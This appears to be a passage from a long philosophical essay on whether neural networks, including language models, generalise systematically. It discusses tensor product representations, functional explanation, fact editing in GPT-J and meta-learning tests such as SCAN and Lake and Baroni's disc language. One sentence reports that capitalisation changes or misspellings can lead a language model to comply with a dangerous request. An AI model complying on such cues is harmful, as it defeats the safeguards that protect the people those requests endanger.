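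Fodor and McLaughlin's argument about necessity is harder to answer. An engineer can wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa or, just as easily, so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents zSq. Nothing about networks as such favours the first. Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too vague a target, and that tensor product architecture is not neutral between the two. Once a network has vectors for a, b and R and for the roles, the same multiplication and addition will produce every variant. That is true, but classicists make the same point about grammars, and it doesn't explain why a brain or a trained network should use tensor products. Hadley, who argued against Fodor and McLaughlin, doubted that any existing connectionist system would fare better than Smolensky's if their analysis were correct.

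### Smolensky's reply

In the 1990 paper, Smolensky treats symbolic operations, such as removing the first item of a list, as mathematical relations between patterns of activity. The network need not carry them out as steps in a serial procedure. He did not defend tensor products as a way of running symbolic programs on networks, because he thought a network that merely implemented a symbol system would be just as brittle as that system.

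The example contains one such relation. Changing the sign of the right-hand column turns "Ann loves Bill", [[2, 0], [0, 2]], into "Bill loves Ann", [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. This works for any filler, because changing the sign of a role vector's second number turns lover into beloved and beloved into lover. If Claire is (0, 1), then "Claire loves Ann" is [[1, −1], [2, 0]], and the same operation gives [[1, 1], [2, 0]], which is "Ann loves Claire". The operation never computes a vector for Ann, Bill or Claire, yet its result depends on who filled which role. So a process can be sensitive to structure without first extracting the constituents, unless one defines sensitivity as requiring their presence.

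Smolensky's later defence conceded more than this. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) describes it as the view that the vectors encode classical trees, whose structure explains the facts about compositionality without causing anything. Fodor thought Smolensky was not entitled to that explanation, and he had a point, since it is odd to explain behaviour by a structure that makes no difference to it. But the concession was unnecessary if a cause is something one can change in order to change the effect, because the intervention that replaced Ann with Bill changed the behaviour by changing a constituent.

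Smolensky also had a reason to deny that his networks implement classical systems. Guarini explains that a lower-level account implements a higher-level one only if the higher-level account is a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does. A BASIC program meets this condition because, hardware faults aside, one can predict everything it will do without looking at the machine code. In a "split-level" network, only the equations for individual units are complete, and the description in terms of representations is an approximation.

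The approximation shows up when a network stores too many bindings. Smolensky estimates the interference between bindings when a tensor product network unbinds directly with role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions. If each role vector has N numbers, the unwanted contributions from other fillers are expected to add up to as much as the correct filler at about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 bindings, or about 23 for N = 300. He calls this estimate very conservative because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Where a classical program with too little memory would drop an item or stop, the network returns the right filler with more and more of the others mixed in, and no rule about whole symbols predicts those mixtures.

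### Two kinds of compositionality

In *Compositionality*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1990) distinguished two kinds of composition. Composition is concatenative if the constituents survive intact inside the compound, as words do in a sentence. It is merely functional if general, reliable procedures can build the compound from its constituents and recover them from it. Van Gelder argued that the classical account needs concatenative composition, and that connectionists can have functional composition without implementing a language of thought.

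Encoding sentences with prime numbers is a simple case of functional composition. If Ann is 3 and Bill is 5, a sentence can be encoded as 2 to the power of the lover's number times 3 to the power of the beloved's number. "Ann loves Bill" is then 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944, and "Bill loves Ann" is 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. Neither result contains the digit 3 or 5, but factorising it recovers both people and their roles.

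Van Gelder's "functional compositionality" is a claim about a system's internal representations. The word "functional" has a different meaning in "functional specification", which leaves the inside of a system open. Two systems with the same functional specification can therefore differ in whether they have functional compositionality. Functional compositionality means that constituents can be recovered from a system's representations, but it does not establish that the system uses them.

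Aydede denies that concatenation matters to the classical account. On his reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires only that representations have combinatorial structure and that processes are causally sensitive to it. How a system physically achieves this is an implementation detail. If Smolensky's networks satisfy both conditions, he argues, they are languages of thought of a new and possibly exciting kind. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and others.

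Much of this disagreement is about the word "classical". Guarini and Aydede could agree on every fact about a given network and still differ over whether to call it classical. Experiments could still test whether the network uses the constituents that a researcher can recover, and whether an account in terms of those constituents predicts everything the network does, including its mistakes.

### Chalmers's experiment

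In 1990, the philosopher David Chalmers published an experiment on whether a network could rearrange the parts encoded in its vectors in one step, without unpacking the vectors first. He thought that a network which unpacked its vectors, rearranged the parts and packed them up again would only be implementing a classical program.

The task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, such as "John love Michael" into "Michael is love by John". Five names and five verbs gave 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences, each with a passive partner. One network, of a type Jordan Pollack invented, learned to compress each sentence into a vector of 13 numbers and expand the vector back into the sentence. Chalmers then trained a second network, on 75 of the 125 pairs, to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive. For the other 50 pairs, every vector it produced expanded into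 the correct passive sentence. Chalmers also trained a network for the reverse task, with the same success.

The second network never received the words one by one, and nothing in its design extracted them. It had one hidden layer between its 13 inputs and 13 outputs. Yet it put the names in the right places in 50 sentences it had not trained on, which is hard to explain if the words had no influence on the process. This casts doubt, at least for small cases, on Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that processes can respond only to constituents that are present.

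The cases were very small, though. On average, each name was the subject of 15 of the 75 training sentences, so the network had ample practice with every name in every position. Kim and Linzen's test with Lina, who is never an object in training, is much more demanding. The compressing network had also trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the network that transformed them. Finally, Chalmers changed whole sentences rather than parts of a vector, so his result is equally compatible with a hidden layer that unbinds the names and with one that works more like the change of sign in the worked example.

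In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder listed Chalmers's model among several proposed answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that any of these models explained systematicity in a non-classical way. Three years later, Aydede judged that nobody yet knew whether genuine structure-sensitivity was possible without explicit constituents.

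### Two speakers of one language

The discussion so far has asked whether a constituent can do causal work without being a separate piece of a representation. The philosopher Gareth Evans had earlier described a case that raises the question of causal work without specifying what representations look like. His language has 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates.

Two speakers understand the same 100 sentences. One has 100 separate dispositions, each linking a whole sentence to its meaning. The other has twenty, one for each word, and uses two of them to understand any sentence. Both speakers give the same answers when asked what the sentences mean, so they share a functional specification. The philosopher W. V. Quine had questioned what could make it true that a speaker follows one set of unspoken rules and not another, if both fit the speaker's behaviour equally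 well. Evans answered that it depends on what causes the behaviour. A single state helps to explain how the second speaker understands both "a is F" and "a is G", while the first speaker's understanding of each sentence has a separate explanation.

The two speakers learn differently. Suppose each has heard 19 sentences, which combine the name a with all ten predicates and the predicate F with the nine other names. The speaker with a state for each word now has everything needed to understand the remaining 81 sentences, while the speaker with a list has to acquire them one at a time.

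The difference between the speakers also shows in what they lose after an injury. An injury that destroys the second speaker's state for a removes exactly ten sentences, one for each predicate. If it also destroys the state for F, the total is 19. The first speaker could lose "a is F" and keep "a is G". Such patterns are good evidence, but they can mislead. Ten entries in a list might be stored side by side in the brain, so that one injury destroys them all, and a speaker might work out a new sentence from its parts and then store it whole. A better test would be to change the suspected state directly and see which sentences are affected.

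Martin Davies turned this idea into a general condition, which he called causal systematicity. It applies to a group of transitions from input to output that share a pattern, such as understanding each of the ten sentences about a. The process behind them is causally systematic relative to that pattern if the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. A process can therefore be systematic relative to one pattern but not another. For example, a speaker might have ten states, one for each name, each holding a separate list of what that name means with each predicate. This speaker would be systematic with respect to names but not predicates.

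Davies did not think that networks with distributed representations could meet the condition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains why. Davies held that the same mechanism can process all inputs of one kind only if those inputs share a property that triggers it. In a distributed network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", and if the two patterns have no part in common, different mechanisms may process them. This resembles Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, and the reply is similar. Two patterns can differ in every number and still give the same result when a later process multiplies each by the same vector.

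### Causal systematicity in language models

Budding argues that large language models can meet a weaker version of Davies's condition. Their input layers give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and Budding suggests that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through a shared mechanism. But similarity alone can't be enough, because "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar vectors and the model must distinguish them. The argument therefore depends on evidence about the model's internal processing.

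Budding takes that evidence from 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where GPT-J, an early large language model, stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer answered correctly, then restored them piece by piece until the right answer came back. This pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. They then altered the weights of one such block so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The edited model gave the new answer to the prompt they had used and usually to paraphrases of it, while most of its answers about other things stayed the same.

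We would expect this pattern if the model's answers to all the ways of asking where the tower is had a common cause. If the model had memorised each prompt separately, the edit should have changed its answer to one prompt but not to the paraphrases. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places identified by tracing, so tracing may not reliably locate the common cause. The cause may also be spread over several layers.

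The edits show that different wordings of one fact share a cause, but the same would be true of Evans's speaker who stored all 100 sentences separately, if several wordings led to each entry. Editing the entry for "a is F" would change that speaker's answer to every paraphrase of the sentence and leave "a is G" alone, which is what Meng and colleagues counted as success. The experiment therefore supports causal systematicity relative to facts, but it is not evidence for or against causal systematicity relative to names and predicates.

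Systematic generalisation needs the second kind. Testing for it requires replacing whatever state represents the Eiffel Tower with the state for Big Ben, and checking whether the model's answers about the tower's city, height and age all change together.

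## Functional specifications as explanations

A researcher has to work out how a model represents the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben before swapping one for the other inside it. On functional accounts, systematic generalisation may be explainable without working out how the model represents things. But the term "functional account" is used for three different things, and they don't all explain the same thing.

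### Three kinds of functional account

A functional specification of one of the small transformers that learned to handle "Lina" as an object gives only the network's output for each input. One line might be that, for any name N, the network turns "A cat rolled N" into a formula in which N is what was rolled. An accurate specification would also list the exceptions.

A functional analysis breaks the ability into simpler abilities and puts them in order. For example, the network might find the verb, find the noun that follows it, and copy that noun into the slot for whatever undergoes the action. The analysis doesn't specify which attention heads do the copying. It is still a claim about the steps the network takes, so it could be false even if the specification is true of that network.

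A computational-level account, in Marr's sense, specifies the function a system computes and explains why the system computes it. Kim and Linzen generated their sentences from a grammar that treats names as interchangeable, so a function that handles all names alike gives the correct formulas. The transformers came to compute something close to this function because training penalised every departure from those formulas, on data in which many other names appeared as both subject and object.

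### Analysis into simpler abilities

The philosopher Robert Cummins set out the method in *Functional analysis* (1975), contrasting it with explaining an ability by a general law. We can explain why a submerged cork rises by combining the fact that it is less dense than water with Archimedes' principle, which covers every object in water. To explain how an assembly line makes its product, we instead list what each worker or machine can do and the order in which they do it. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake from a recipe if no step requires special skill. In a circuit diagram, each symbol stands for anything with a certain capacity, so an engineer can see how the device works without knowing what its parts are made of.

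Some analyses are true but explain very little. For example, the circulatory system can make its noise at different tempos because the heart can beat at different rates, but this ability of the heart is too similar to the one it is meant to explain. Cummins thinks an analysis explains more when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain and of a different type, so that more of the explanation comes from how they are organised. By this standard, an ability to handle names in object position would be no use as an explanation of success with Lina. An analysis into finding a noun and copying it explains much more, since neither step requires any grasp of what the sentence means.

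Functional analysis is best suited to identifying the internal steps a network takes. It also helps explain a single success, such as a correct formula for Lina. It does not explain why the network has these simpler abilities, or why other networks should have them too.

Cummins himself warned against explaining why something exists by what it does. Biologists sometimes suggest that organisms have an organ because of its function, but he thinks this gets evolution wrong, because mutations arise regardless of their effects and selection only removes some of the organisms that carry them. In neural networks, however, the learning algorithm calculates at each training step how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. A weight's effect on the output therefore helps determine its later value. So even if Cummins is right about organs, we can explain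 a network's weights partly by what they contribute to the task, and computational-level accounts of networks rely on explanations of this sort.

### Function-theoretic explanation

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Frances Egan argues that we can explain an ability without first breaking it into simpler ones. The theorist identifies a mathematical function the system computes, then shows how computing it gives the system that ability in its normal environment.

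Egan's most detailed example is the control of eye movements. People can hold their eyes still at any angle for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain must somehow store the eyes' current position. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about the velocity of each eye movement and adds them up over time. In other words, it integrates. If x(0) is the starting angle and v the velocity, the angle at time t is:

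x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

Suppose the eyes start at 0 degrees, turn right at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, then turn left at 100 degrees per second for another 0.05 seconds. The network should end in the state for 10 − 5 = 5 degrees to the right.

Once we recognise an integrator, we can replace a long list of inputs and outputs with a single function that mathematicians already understand, and predict the output for movements that nobody has recorded. The explanation also needs a fact about the system's surroundings. Egan points out that a visual system can recover the shape of a moving object from three views of four points only because most objects are rigid. For Lina, the corresponding fact is that English names can generally be either subject or object.

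A critic could object that a functional specification merely describes behaviour in mathematical terms, just as Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets, which do not compute anything. Egan replies that computing a function requires a particular causal pattern. A device adds if we can assign numbers to its physical states so that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m. Some philosophers have argued that every physical system computes every function if we have enough freedom in assigning the numbers. We have much less freedom with a transformer, at least for its inputs and outputs, because its designers decide before training which numbers stand for which tokens.

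Egan thinks these explanations can also account for mistakes. Someone who has drunk too much may reach past a cup because their motor system miscalculated the path from hand to cup. A record of which neurons fired would not show that the calculation was wrong, because it doesn't include the correct answer. The function provides that answer, both here and for the Lina networks, where nothing in the activations marks a formula as incorrect.

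However, Egan's mistakes are malfunctions, in which alcohol (or, for a calculator, water) disrupts the normal sequence of states. A transformer that gets Lina wrong is working normally, with the same weights and arithmetic as when it gets her right. Calling its output a mistake doesn't explain why it fails on this sentence and not on another. The mapping from sentences to meanings also gives no reason to expect that changing only the notation would raise the score, as it did when Wu and colleagues simplified the formulas.

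### Symbolic problems and approximate solutions

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a computational-level account of both people and networks. They observe that the evidence for symbols in the mind came largely from behaviour, since people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do these things to a comparable degree, judged by the standards we apply to people, so the behaviour is no longer good evidence that the mind's algorithm is symbolic. But these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which Griffiths and colleagues count as symbolic systems. They conclude that symbolic systems describe the problem to be solved, and that networks approximate the solution.

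Part of their evidence is that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Another piece of evidence comes from meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems. In each problem k, the network receives a few examples, D_train^(k), and must answer further items, D_test^(k), that it can get right only by generalising from the examples. The training algorithm scores its answers to these further items, so the network is trained to generalise. It is then given a new problem, K + 1. Networks trained this way can be more systematic than ordinary ones and can match human responses, including human errors, better than purely symbolic models do, but they still make some unsystematic errors.

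If this is right, it partly explains why networks of quite different designs end up with similar abilities, since they learned from data with the same structure. But the data can't be the whole explanation. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks often fail to generalise systematically even when their training data are perfectly systematic, and in the Lina results, transformers did far better than LSTMs after learning from the same sentences. An account of why a network computes a function therefore has to include the network's design. Griffiths and colleagues already make a general claim about internal steps when they suggest that attention helps because information at one position can direct the network to another, much as a symbolic program looks up an address in memory.

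Computational-level accounts can explain errors that result from gaps in the training data, as Moisio and colleagues do for the failures on "The cake on the table burned". Other errors are harder to explain from the task and the data alone. Griffiths and colleagues note that a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can lead a language model to comply with a dangerous request. A symbolic description of the task gives no reason to expect this. They also point out that people depart from symbolic ideals. For instance, beliefs about the world affect how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

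Griffiths and colleagues do not think that matching human behaviour is enough. They call for research into the internal workings of networks, and warn that even the most successful models "will not provide theoretical value unless they can be interpreted". Networks might turn out to implement traditional symbol systems, or to work so differently that cognitive science should drop symbols. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. Their argument therefore undermines any inference from behaviour to the presence or absence of symbols.

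### Good models that do not reveal causes

Scientists often use models that leave out causes. The philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models can be good scientific models of this kind. Such a model can capture what they call modal structure, which includes what is possible, probable or necessary in a system. For example, Kepler's model of the solar system describes how the planets move but not the forces that move them. It still implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, like the Moon, because Venus orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit.

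A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and Ladyman and Nefdt cite evidence that these probabilities reflect the structure of the language. In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall, and 82% of the time with four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb. Julie Kallini and colleagues later found that a small version of GPT-2 did poorly at learning altered forms of English that broke the rules of human languages. This suggests that the languages the model learns readily overlap with those that are possible for humans, though it doesn't show that the model and human speakers share any mechanism. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the heavens, and don't claim that language models are accurate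 models of human thought.

In Ladyman and Nefdt's argument, the network is the model and human language is its subject. To apply the argument to explanations of networks, we have to treat the specification as the model and the network as its subject. A specification that correctly predicted a network's output for any new sentence would then capture the network's modal structure, and it could be good science without identifying any mechanism. This seems right, but a good model need not be a good explanation. Ptolemy's model predicted well, but Aizawa used it as an example of prediction that rests on an arbitrary assumption. Ladyman and Nefdt themselves note that scientists do not regard every successful predictive model as relevant to explanation.

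### A machine that looks everything up

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that meets any behavioural specification. Block was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it, as in the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and types the fourth sentence. Its replies always make sense, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to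 someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other.

We can build a similar machine for Kim and Linzen's test by storing every training and test sentence with its formula. It would translate "A cat rolled Lina" perfectly and have the same specification as an ideal network. But it would not have generalised, because someone entered each answer in advance. So we can't tell from a bare specification whether there is any systematic generalisation to explain. We also can't use it to answer any of the three questions. It includes the fact that the network gets Lina right but not the reason, leaves out the internal steps, and does not explain why a whole kind of system should be systematic. It either lists the network's errors without explaining them or leaves them out.

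One objection to Block is that his machine could not exist. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable counterexample is enough. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends behavioural tests against the worry about memorised answers by arguing that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test.

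Feasibility does matter when explaining an actual network. A network could easily store the thousand or so sentences of a typical test, but one that had only memorised its training examples would have no entry for "A cat rolled Lina". A correct answer, together with a record of the training data, therefore rules out the simplest kind of lookup table, but not the many other procedures that would give the same answer, such as Bruns's templates.

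Another objection is that any table must run out, whereas an intelligent system could go on talking indefinitely. Block answers that people run out too, because they get bored, forget and die. If we say that people could carry on with unlimited memory and patience, we are separating their language processing from their memory and motivation, which is a claim about their internal workings. A transformer likewise accepts only a limited number of tokens, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and some enormous table would match it exactly. To claim that it computes a function over sentences of any length, we would have to say what it would do if it could accept longer inputs, and that depends on how it works. Block makes a similar point about the proposal to count a system as intelligent only if it avoids explosive growth in the resources it needs, which would be a condition on its internal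 processing.

Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Even if he is right about conversation, this would not show that bare specifications of the Lina networks are explanations, because a table of formulas can give exactly the same outputs as an ideal network.

A computational-level account is better at distinguishing the transformer from the table. The table gives the right formulas because its makers wrote each one down, while the transformer gives them because training favoured a function that also covers sentences outside the training data. We can tell the two apart by their histories, without looking inside either, but we can't work out their internal steps that way. Kelly observes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the training objective constrains a system but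 does not describe the organisation that satisfies the constraint. Kelly compares an explanation that stops at the objective to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river has its shape.

### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanisms?

Block's objection does not apply to functional analysis, because an analysis into finding a noun and copying it would be false of a lookup table. In 2011, however, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analyses are only sketches of mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what each part does and how the parts are organised. A functional analysis describes the activities but leaves out the parts. Adding the parts makes it a mechanistic explanation, so on their view functional analysis is not a separate kind of explanation. *Functional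 Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, an early summary of their argument, concludes that psychological explanation is not independent of neuroscience, since both fields describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana 2025) reconstructs the core of the argument from two premises: functional analyses and mechanistic explanations represent the same kind of dependency, and explanations that represent the same kind of dependency belong to the same kind. The first premise is the controversial one. Piccinini and Craver defend it by arguing that activities and the objects involved in them depend on each other, so a description of the activities alone is incomplete. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with reasons about what such analyses ought to be.

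The philosopher David Kaplan states the mechanists' demand more exactly: the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the relations among the variables to causal relations among its parts. Otherwise, he argues, we cannot distinguish an account of how a system does something from an account of how it might. His worry is justified in Lina's case, because both finding and copying a noun and using Bruns's templates would give the correct formula.

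Still, requiring a separate part for each variable seems too strict. Egan points out that in Seung's model each eye position corresponds to a state of the whole network, and no single neuron or smaller group stands for it. Smolensky's tensor products are similar, since no entry in the grid for "Ann loves Bill" belongs to Ann alone. A mechanist could accept patterns across the whole network as organisational features. Egan replies that the demand would then require only that the network implement the model somehow. She agrees that a full explanation of an ability includes the mechanism, but she thinks the explanatory force of a functional account comes from the function it identifies, just as we can explain a forest fire by saying that someone lit it, without describing the chemistry.

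Other defenders of functional explanation argue that leaving out a system's parts can be an advantage. A calculator and a brain can both add, but they are built so differently that a description of their circuits would miss what they have in common. Sergio Daniel Barberis accepts that in a minimal sense functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are not distinct, but argues that explanations involve trade-offs. If so, adding structural detail does not always make an explanation better.

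The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro offers an example from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them one more number and asked whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to answer yes or no. If they had checked the numbers one by one and stopped at a match, they would have needed 3.5 comparisons on average to find a number on a six-item list, and six to rule out a number that was not on it. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list every time. Shapiro argues that this explains why the times were equal, and that knowing which parts of the brain do the checking would add nothing to the explanation.

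Rumana concedes the point for questions about why one thing happened rather than another, and for questions about general types of behaviour. Rumana thinks the mechanism sketch argument works when we want to know everything a particular event depended on. If someone asks why a transformer wrote "Lina" in the slot rather than "cat", it may be enough to say that it copies the noun after the verb. But if they ask for everything this one output depended on, the answer has to include the weights and activations.

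Rumana suggests another defence of functional analysis, based on tasks. Psychologists analyse an ability as a way of doing a task, and the task determines which responses are correct. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, a functional analysis contains something that a description of the mechanism lacks. Kim and Linzen's test fits this view because its correct formulas are fixed in advance.

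A functional analysis can explain errors that follow from the procedure itself. Bruns's template program did this for one category of errors in trained transformers, although Bruns had not identified the heads responsible. Other errors arise from the way a network carries out its procedure. For instance, we need the actual vectors to predict how an overloaded tensor product network will mix up its fillers. An analysis that fits every training run equally well also cannot explain why Kim and Linzen's runs differed, so a researcher has to look at the weights to find out.

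## What behavioural tests of systematic generalisation show

Researchers usually test for systematic generalisation by keeping some combinations out of a network's training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, set out the design in general terms. Suppose every input x has K parts, c_1 to c_K, and the correct output is:

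f(x) = g(φ_1(c_1), ..., φ_K(c_K))

Each φ_k translates one part, and g combines the translations. The researcher splits the possible inputs into a training set and a test set, making sure that every part occurs in the training set. For instance, ten verbs and ten adverbs make 100 commands. A network might train on 60 that together contain all twenty words, and then be tested on the other 40. If it has learned the translations and how they combine, it can get all 40 right.

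How much a good score means depends on which combinations the researcher held out of training. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished three grades of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to classify current tests. A weakly systematic system can handle a new sentence if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic system can also handle new sentences with embedded clauses, if each word in the clause appeared in the same position in a simple training sentence. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, in both simple sentences and embedded clauses. Hadley thought this grade came closest to what people do. By his standard, Chalmers's passive sentences tested only weak systematicity,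 while "A cat rolled Lina" tests strong systematicity, at least for names in simple sentences.

The difference between grades can be large in practice. In 2018, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to turn a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into a sequence of actions. Vegner and colleagues suspect that weak systematicity is enough when researchers choose the test commands at random, because those commands are made of phrases the network has already met. In a harder version, "jump" appears in training only on its own, and the test asks for commands like "jump twice". Standard transformers later got every command right in the random version and under 1% right in the harder one. SCAN is now mainly of historical interest. Vegner and colleagues cite an argument that simple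 modelling tricks can produce good scores on it without structured representations.

### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer and changed how it learned. They tested it on an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured discs. "Dax" means a red disc, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are functions:

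- "Fep" repeats the disc before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. People and networks saw 14 example strings with their discs and had to work out the discs for ten new strings. A fourth colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN, but all ten new strings combined it with function words.

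Lake and Baroni trained the network for this by meta-learning, the practice on many small learning problems that Griffiths and colleagues discuss. Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 practice problems, each with its own random grammar of four colour words and three functions. "Dax" might mean red in one problem and be a function in the next, so memorising its meaning was useless. The network received the examples and a new string as one input. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and gave the network the test grammar, which they had kept out of the practice problems.

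Whether this tests strong systematicity depends on whether the practice problems count as training. The fourth colour word never appears beside a function in the 14 examples, but it had appeared in many different positions, with other meanings, in the practice problems.

Without this practice, a transformer trained only on the 14 examples got none of the ten new strings right in any of ten runs. With it, the best run got all ten right, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. The 25 people in the comparison were right 80.7% of the time without such practice, although they learned the functions in stages and with some feedback.

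Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make human-like mistakes, such as the common one of giving one disc for each word, as if the function words were colours too. In training the main version of the network, they therefore replaced 20% of the correct answers with errors of the kinds people made, choosing that share to match human accuracy. When they sampled this network's answers, 82.4% were correct, compared with 80.7% for people, but this similarity is partly a result of how they set up the training. It is more informative that the network tended to make more errors on the strings people found harder, with a correlation of 0.79, though over only ten strings.

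A similar method also worked on parts of two older tests. Lake and Baroni cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. On the lexical part of Kim and Linzen's test, which includes the sentences about Lina, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every item wrong on the part of Kim and Linzen's test that uses new sentence structures, and on SCAN commands that call for longer outputs than any in training. Lake and Baroni nevertheless concluded that a standard network could now match human systematicity, and that this met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

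### New strings for the same network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that generalised best, which was trained only on correct answers. They kept Lake and Baroni's 14 examples and generated 100 random new strings from the same grammar. They tried each string with every assignment of words and colours, because the assignment should make no difference to a system that has learned the rules. The network solved 51 of the strings under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

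Lake and Baroni's test includes a string that, with English words for the functions, has the form "new surround new after new thrice", where "new" is the colour word that the examples show only on its own. The network had solved this string, so Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the first "new" with a familiar colour word. The correct answer is then three discs of the new colour, followed by familiar, new, familiar. The network got this right in only 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46%. When they wrote to Lake, he suggested shuffling the order of the examples, as in training, which raised the count to 2,785, or 64%.

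Some of the errors are defensible. In 1,045 of the original 4,320 assignments, the network answered as if "surround" applied to everything after it, which the grammar doesn't allow but a reasonable reader might try. The other 1,282 errors don't fit any reading of the string.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure, because the network could apply this pattern to some colour words but not reliably to others. The solved string doesn't fully show this on its own, because its three colour words are the same. The right answer is six discs of one colour, so a network could put them in the wrong order and still score a point. But the network had also solved another of Lake and Baroni's ten strings, which has the same form but three different colours, so the order matters.

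Accuracy even depended on which colour was new. With the examples in fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples helped with every colour, but yellow remained the worst, at 41%. Lake and Baroni had paired words and colours at random throughout training, so nothing in the task made yellow harder.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also varied how many times the repeating function repeats a disc. Functions in the practice problems had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times, and within the range it did worse as the number grew. Outside the range, it failed even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. They then trained new networks on problems without functions of length four. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times,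 although they had practised with shorter and longer functions.

Lake and Baroni, however, had found 26 rules that no practice problem had used, and their best networks applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. Each of these rules had a right-hand side of eight items, a length the networks had practised. Together, the experiments suggest that the networks can handle a new arrangement of a familiar length but not a new length. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method does not extend to problems unlike those in training, so the failure with nine repetitions is unsurprising. The failures on ordinary strings damage their claim more, because those strings use the test grammar itself.

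Woydt and colleagues question how new the grammars were. Lake and Baroni had held back 200 grammars to check progress during training. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of them repeated a combination of functions from a practice problem. A network could do well on those by recognising a familiar set of functions and filling in the labels. The network's lowest score on any of the 200 grammars was 41%, and there it confused a word for "twice" with one for "thrice". However, Woydt and colleagues appear to have used the version trained on human-like errors, which should get about a fifth of its answers wrong.

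### Human errors and the original challenge

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Lake and Baroni's network does not behave systematically, and that even if it did, this would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

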